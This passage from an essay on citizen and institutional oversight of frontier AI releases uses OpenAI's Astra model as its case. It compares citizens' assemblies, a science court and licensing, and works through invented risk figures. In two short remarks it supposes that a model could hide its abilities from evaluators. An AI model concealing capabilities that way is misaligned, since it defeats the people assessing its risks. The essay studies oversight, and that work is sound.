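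But somebody has to choose which two sides the jury hears. OpenAI had at least three options for Astra, and a jury offered only two might never consider the best one. Equal time could also make a fringe view look as well supported as the mainstream one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* adds that jurors would arrive with preconceptions and that legislators could ignore their verdict. Preconceptions matter less here than in a criminal trial because Pamuk wants jurors to bring their political beliefs, but the jury would have to be large enough to include a fair range of them.

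Pamuk intends the verdict to be advisory, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). She also proposes letting scientific advisory committees publish minority opinions instead of a single unanimous recommendation, which would be easy to adopt. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could have published any dissent about Astra, with the dangerous details removed, and outsiders would have known whether the company's own experts agreed.

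### Proposals for AI in 2026

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, assigns work to assemblies task by task. An assembly should say what a society values and how much risk it will bear. It shouldn't diagnose a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly helped set beforehand, and an assembly should later review whether they acted legitimately. This division is sensible, but the release of a new model doesn't quite fit any of the four tasks. Somebody has to apply the assembly's limits to Astra, and Xiyue doesn't say who.

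In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri (2026) wants public institutions to write the rules that govern important models. A legislature or regulator would adopt a model's "constitution", publish the reasons for it and revise it regularly. Citizens' panels could help to draft it, and the institution would have to adopt their proposals or justify departing from them. OpenAI has voluntarily explained some of its own departures from public input, but under Abiri's scheme the public institution would make those decisions instead.

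Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully. This seems too weak a standard, because people can evidently accept rules they have no control over. He cites research in which putting a policy into legal form made Chinese respondents see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. But he also warns against consultation that is only ceremonial, and the duty he proposes to justify departures is useful whether or not it makes people feel better about the rules.

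Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a more detailed plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would check the submissions and could recall the council if models changed.

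The contracts would give the council more influence than most panels have had. But Frazier would let industry experts help write the briefing, and companies could submit constitutions that suited them. The council would also choose how models behave, but not whether companies may release them, so OpenAI could have trained Astra on an approved constitution and still released it on the same day.

In *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, One Project, a non-profit co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, calls for a Global AI Assembly in which citizens' assemblies would set goals and forbid unacceptable risks. An expert body answerable to them would write enforceable standards. The proposal compares this arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but governments run that agency, not citizens. It also describes the French climate convention's recommendations as binding,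 although the government weakened many of them.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has tried a more limited version. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online adverts, many of which used AI fakes. It then chose 447 people to deliberate in groups of ten (Tang recounts this in SayIt's *Audrey Tang*). AI only facilitated, and members had to persuade the others at their table before an idea went forward. Polls don't offer this kind of discussion. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad indication of what people think of particular proposals.

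### How much evidence is enough

All these designs are easier to run if experts can report the facts without making value judgements. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

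Suppose an evaluator has to declare Astra's safeguards adequate or inadequate, and thinks there is a 5% chance they are inadequate. Let *k* be how many times worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. Clearing Astra then has an expected loss of 0.05 × *k*, and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1, so she should clear it only if *k* is below 19. If two evaluators agree on all the evidence but one sets *k* at 10 and the other at 100, the first will call the safeguards adequate and the second will call them inadequate.

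The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. In his view, the evaluator should report the 5% and let somebody else decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that settling on 5% also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Isaac Levi objected that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and that only action requires this kind of value judgement. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's defenders have not refuted either objection.

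Heather Douglas, one of those defenders, argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values properly influence how much evidence scientists demand throughout their work, including when they choose methods and interpret data, but that wanting a result must never count as evidence for it. An evaluator has to decide whether to count Astra's attack on the less protected version of the browser before she can estimate any probability, and she may well count it if she fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm.

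Jeffrey's advice is still good. Evaluators should give probabilities with ranges, and list the doubtful cases so that others can count them differently. But this doesn't remove every value judgement. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, whose work is close to an evaluator's.

The problem is most serious for Christiano, because experts who choose the means would also choose which errors to risk. He could reply that citizens should set the standard of evidence as well as the aims. Xiyue's assemblies could set that standard too. Pamuk's court already takes the problem into account, since jurors hear scientists argue about whether the evidence is sufficient. In Frazier's plan, CAISI would make sure that no constitution posed "undue risks", but deciding which risks are "undue" requires a value judgement,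 so the council would need to see what CAISI had rejected and why. One Project's expert body would face similar choices whenever it turned a goal into a standard. Abiri's requirement to publish reasons would at least make such choices visible.

### Panels are slow

The French climate convention took about nine months, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that it might be Critical. One Project claims that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that standing assemblies would be faster than legislatures. This is plausible if the members are already in place, because recruiting and briefing them takes much of the time. Frazier's council could meet about a new model within days. However, its members would be known for two years, which would give companies plenty of time to court them.

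Christiano and Xiyue largely avoid the problem because their citizens decide in advance. Abiri's rules would also be in place before the model was built. But citizens can't set limits on dangers nobody has thought of. A panel in 2023 might well have said nothing about models that hide their abilities. An assembly could deal with this by requiring a release to wait whenever evaluators find a serious danger that the assembly's limits don't cover. Pamuk's court is harder to speed up because it needs a particular dispute to judge, but a standing pool of briefed jurors could probably hear a case within a few weeks.

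### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Abiri wants panels' materials and proceedings to be public and reviewable, and Tang, in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), calls for every check on AI to be open, transparent and verifiable. These demands conflict with security if they cover every detail of an attack. For example, Pamuk's scientists could not explain in open court how Astra broke into a browser.

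Much of the evidence is less sensitive than that. For example, OpenAI published how long Astra needed for the browser attack without publishing the attack itself. Citizens who set general limits, as Christiano and Xiyue propose, need even less access to secret material. One Project argues that its assembly would not approve individual classified operations, just as Congress does not approve individual military missions. Frazier's council could also rely on public summaries of how each constitution performed.

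A court or review panel would sometimes need to see secret information. British courts that hear secret evidence in immigration cases use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent a person's interests without telling him what the evidence is. A science court could likewise use scientists with clearance on both sides. The jurors would have to trust these scientists about the secret information, so those on opposing sides should at least come from organisations with different interests.

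### People at risk in other countries

After the second 737 MAX crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. They could protect their airspace without American permission. But no country could protect its water plants by banning Astra, because an attacker could use the model from another country.

This is a problem for Abiri's suggestion that a national or local body write the basic rules for a global model and that other places add their own. He is probably right that people rarely recognise a single global settlement as theirs. Local additions could work for political content or medical advice, but they fail for cyber attacks because everyone has to live with the same release. Anne Jeffrey's menu of options fails for the same reason. Christiano's citizens, Pamuk's jurors and Frazier's councillors would also all come from one country, so they might ignore people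 elsewhere.

One Project argues that a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips and could enforce common rules. This might restrain developers, but it would leave out most of the people at risk unless the assembly included them.

In August 2026, Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed that companies such as OpenAI and Google use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people worldwide and produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then improve the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and then a global one could ratify or replace it. Landemore admits that the chatbots' users may not represent humanity and that the models have values of their own. The constitution would have roughly the authority of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce.

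In the early stage, the companies would control both the questions and the summary of the answers. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a similar complaint about existing company exercises. Landemore wants the United Nations to run the final assembly partly to prevent such control. Until then, a national regulator could learn from a global draft what people in other countries fear, but would not have to act on it.

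### An illustration: licensing Astra

The following illustrative design combines several of these ideas. Its figures are invented, and no country has tried all of it. It assumes a law requiring developers to get a licence before they release a model with dangerous abilities or use it widely inside the company. Developers could try to capture the scheme at the outset by lobbying for a definition of "dangerous" that excludes their own models.

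**Citizens set the limit.** A year before Astra exists, three panels of 100 people chosen by lot consider how much risk a new model may add. Rival groups write the panels' briefings. Each panel proposes a limit on the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands. The proposed limits are 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the middle one becomes law. The panels also decide how cautious to be about uncertainty, and require the high end of the evaluators' range to fall below the limit.

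The way a risk is worded could distort the limit that panels choose. A risk of 1 in 1,000 over a decade sounds worse than 1 in 10,000 a year, though the two are about the same. If the limit for each model were 1 in 10,000 a year, ten models that just met it would together add a risk of about 1 in 1,000 every year, so the panels would also need to cap the total. The organisers could favour the industry by choosing certain questions or witnesses, and a government could keep calling new panels until one set a limit it liked.

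Officials have tried numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive holds that an industrial activity should expose no member of the public to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Citizens have advised on values. From 2002, a Citizens Council of 30 people advised NICE, which decides what treatments England's health service should pay for. Most members favoured a "rule of rescue" giving extra weight to people in immediate danger of death, but NICE declined to adopt one. Citizens' panels do not appear to have set a binding numerical limit for a technology like AI.

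**Evaluators measure the model.** When OpenAI gives its warning on 7 August, a public office assigns two teams of evaluators by lottery and pays them from a fund that all developers must pay into. The teams estimate that 100 capable criminal groups will try to misuse Astra each year. Each group has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards. A group that gets past them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack that kills thousands and would not have happened without Astra. The added risk is 100 × 0.005 × 0.0001, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit.

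But the evaluators are unsure about the safeguards and put the chance of getting past them between 0.2% and 5%, so the added risk could be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000. Astra fails under the panels' rule, but it would have passed on the same evidence if the panels had required only the central estimate to meet the limit.

Giving the model only to vetted defenders would need a separate risk estimate, because they get looser safeguards. If a single criminal group passed the vetting and got Astra's full abilities, it would add a risk of 1 in 10,000, twice the central estimate for all 100 groups without vetted access.

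Random assignment and central payment worked for pollution audits in Gujarat, but engineers there could check a reading by repeating it, which nobody can do with a forecast of a rare catastrophe. The office could reward accuracy on questions whose answers become known, such as whether anyone defeats the safeguards within three months, and it could publish disagreements between the teams, as Pamuk suggests for advisory committees. OpenAI could still influence the result by controlling access to the model, by hiring evaluators afterwards, or simply because both teams trained with its staff. Astra might also hide abilities from them.

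**An accountable body decides.** The evaluators' report goes to a licensing agency whose head the legislature can dismiss. The agency can refuse the licence, allow a restricted release or approve a full one, and missing a deadline never counts as approval. It may depart from the panels' limit, perhaps because defenders urgently need the model, but like Abiri's regulators it has to publish its reasons.

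The 27 days OpenAI took would probably not have been enough. Apollo's current project at the company is due to last four months, and a delay that long would leave defenders without the tool. An agency under pressure to hurry might approve a restricted release before it had a reliable estimate for the defenders' version. The agency would also be the obvious target for capture. OpenAI could offer its officials jobs or fund the politicians who oversee them, and a president who wanted to beat a foreign rival could replace the agency's head. Governments have long licensed drugs and nuclear plants this way, with both successes and failures.

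**Other citizens review the decision.** A year later, a new panel of citizens examines whether the agency followed the limits and was honest about its reasons. Experts with security clearances check the secret evidence for the panel. The legislature should appoint these experts, because the agency could otherwise mislead the panel by choosing them itself or by classifying its mistakes. Foreign governments could submit evidence of harm, though their citizens would still have no vote.

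California has something similar for local government. Each county has a civil grand jury of ordinary residents that investigates public bodies every year, although many of the jurors are volunteers rather than a random sample. Officials must reply to the jury's findings in writing within a few months, but they don't have to follow its recommendations.
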